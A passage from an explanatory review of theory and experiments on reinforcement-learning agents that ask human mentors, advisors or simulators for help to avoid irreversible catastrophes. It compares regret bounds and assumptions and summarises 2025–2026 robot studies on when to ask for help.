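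The last reduction extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes risks or rewards, so its behaviour does not depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit on extra risk therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions based on which states the agent reaches next. This means that, at any time, the mentor's probability of being in any given group of states exceeds the agent's by at most about 0.032. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about 0.032 per step relative to the mentor, or 32,000 over the million steps.

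### The price of dimension

The earlier regret bound for $n$ dimensions, roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, also limits the number of questions. It always grows more slowly than $T$, but only just when $n$ is large:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Regret or questions in a million steps | Steps until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 9 | 19/20 | 500,000 | $10^{40}$ |

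The agent has to ask about enough states to cover the space. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.001 takes about 1,000 questions, but covering a nine-dimensional cube as finely would take about $10^{27}$. In nine dimensions the algorithm therefore sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, so it treats much less similar states as familiar. Even so, the upper bound on its questions is half a million in the million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

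### An agent that respects precedent

The pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's paper uses probabilities instead of distances to judge unfamiliar actions. It starts with a countable list of possible environments, which must include the true one, and updates their probabilities as it observes more. At each step it selects the most probable environments until their combined probability reaches $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments.

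To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one environment and one possible description of the mentor's policy according to their current probabilities. It hands over to the mentor if the value of that policy in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event $E$ that has not happened before. Their proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again. Unless $E$ happens, no observation can make this environment less probable relative to the true one. As long as it stays on the agent's list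 of probable environments, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even to have thought of it. However, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the imagined environment. If $w$ is one in a thousand, a guarantee of 95 per cent requires a $\beta$ of 0.99995. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and welcome events, so the agent may leave useful innovations to the mentor.

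The agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But the theorems don't bound how long any of this takes, and the calculations are intractable unless the list of environments is very simple.

### Advisors and roll-outs

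In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can let an advisor choose an action, and the agent then observes both the choice and the result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. An advisor that picks at random among safe actions can qualify.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

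Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can become much better than its advisor. For a discount rate that corresponds to a horizon of a million steps, the regret is about 32,000 and the number of delegations about 32, ignoring constants. But with 100 hypotheses, the constants include a factor of 1,000, which makes the regret bound uninformative unless the horizon is longer than a trillion steps.

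*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that gets help by specifying a policy and requesting a *roll-out*, a record of what happens when that policy runs. This is closer to consulting a simulator than a mentor, because nobody has to know how to act well. Over $T$ steps, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the number of roll-out steps as $\log T$. For a million steps, these are about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constant factors. According to the earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues, both bounds become proportional to $T$ in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

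| Work | Source of help | States | What the agent is given | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Mentor with a fixed policy | Infinitely many | A similarity measure and a class of policies that includes the mentor's | Nearly the mentor's total reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor with a fixed policy | No restriction to finitely many | Countable lists that include the true environment and the mentor's policy | Eventually at least the mentor's level, and probably no unprecedented events |
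| Kosoy | Advisor who never enters a trap | Finitely many | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Maillard and colleagues | Roll-outs of the agent's policies | Finitely many | No list of hypotheses | Low regret unless irreversible actions are too harmful |

### What "no prior knowledge" leaves in

Plaut and colleagues' agent starts without a model of the environment, a list of dangerous actions or a safe policy. They state that it begins with no prior knowledge, but their proof assumes it has other knowledge, which someone must specify correctly.

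The similarity measure is the most demanding requirement. If it rates the top of a staircase as similar to a flat floor, the robot will walk on without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. One such class contains every rule of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $x$ metres". Suppose the agent knows that the mentor brakes at 20 metres and not at 30. If nothing restricted the next distance, it could always fall inside the remaining gap, and the agent could keep making mistakes forever. The theorem therefore assumes either that the next state is random enough to prevent this, or that the class meets a stricter definition of simplicity, which the class of braking rules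 does not.

Finally, the mentor has to be available at every step and answer before the agent acts. The mentor therefore supplies much of the knowledge about the environment that the agent lacks, and the agent can use this knowledge only because it already knows which situations are alike.

### Mentors who make mistakes

A guarantee relative to the mentor is only as good as the mentor, because an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. The agent also stores the mentor's answers, so it can repeat one bad answer from an unfamiliar state in all similar states. The proof also fails if the mentor is inconsistent. If a tired mentor brakes one day and not the next in the same state, no fixed policy in the class matches the answers.

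Kosoy's advisor can perform poorly but must never enter a trap. If it might enter one even rarely, the agent can mistake a fatal action for a safe one. If Cohen and Hutter's mentor causes a harmful event, that event has a precedent, and their theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it. The agent may still learn that the event was bad if the reward reflects the harm.

A mentor may also fail to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is a particular problem when a person watches the agent and steps in to stop it. A complicated series of actions might lead to disaster without looking dangerous, even to a person who would never have carried it out. Copying what mentors do is safer in this respect than relying on their vetoes. If a mentor has never driven on ice, an agent that copies the mentor stays off ice too, even if the mentor doesn't know why it is dangerous.

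*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that can correct an expert's answer instead of following it. The part of its regret bound for the expert's answers depends on how many answers the learner requests, not on the total number of rounds. But the bound also includes the losses from learning how to respond, so it does not rule out a catastrophe during learning.

### What experiments have tested

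The methods of Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter, and Kosoy are supported by proofs but not experiments. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation. Maillard and colleagues' algorithm did better than the standard algorithms R-Max and UCRL on small illustrative grids. Other researchers have trained agents to ask for help in more realistic tasks, but with simpler rules and weaker guarantees or none.

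In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents choose when to ask for help. Each agent mastered a set of training tasks alone and then faced changed versions, in which it could hand control to a simulated expert for a penalty. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm.

No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence in its own action worked significantly better than a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. This counts against theories that assume such a detector is reliable. The scores measured reward minus a penalty for using help, so they do not show how often an agent would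 have avoided an irreparable error.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, gave a robot arm two ways to ask for help. The robot samples ten possible plans and predicts their results. A model that handles images and text then estimates the probability that each distinct result is what the user wants, and the probability that none is. The robot keeps every option above a certain probability, including "none of the above". If the only option left is a plan, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, such as which bin they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls.

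The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past cases to limit how often a set of predictions leaves out the right answer. The team labelled the right options in 80 test scenarios and chose a threshold low enough to keep every right option in 69 of them. This guarantees at least an 85 per cent chance of keeping every right option in a new scenario, if it comes from the same distribution as the 80 and the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate. The guarantee therefore does not cover truly unfamiliar situations, and an error rate of 15 per cent would be far too high where errors are catastrophic.

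The method saved human effort. When the robot had to put a cup in the right bin, people intervened on about 6 per cent of steps, counting each question as one step. They intervened on 10 per cent of steps when a person watched and decided when to step in, and on 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. With that last approach, the robot asked too often because there are often several good ways to pick up a cup, and the copies could disagree about which to use.

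Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also considered whether the helper would be useful. Their robot learned from 134 simulated missions to estimate how much progress it would make with and without help. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs for another task. With the learned alerts, the robot explored 678 square metres and sent 10.7 alerts on average in ten minutes. With fixed rules, such as an alert after 12 seconds without movement, it explored 596 square metres and sent 17.0 alerts. People also reported a lower workload with the learned alerts.

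An agent that asks for help only when it expects the help to be worthwhile may stay silent when it is most uncertain. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent asks for advice only if a cautious estimate of the benefit is at least as high as the price. Suppose the price is 2 and the estimated benefit is 5, give or take 1. The cautious estimate is 4, so the agent asks. If the uncertainty is 4 instead, the cautious estimate is 1 and the agent does not ask, although the advice could be worth 9. This saves money on routine decisions, but an agent facing a possible catastrophe should ask because it is unsure.

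Real helpers are also slower than the theory assumes. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor study, the robot took 11 seconds on average to resume useful exploration after an alert, and only 63 per cent of the learned alerts led to help and then progress. A robot stuck behind a rock can wait that long, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 220 metres in that time. The car needs a safe way to wait, such as a stored policy that brings it to a stop. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor, so their agent abstains instead of asking for help.
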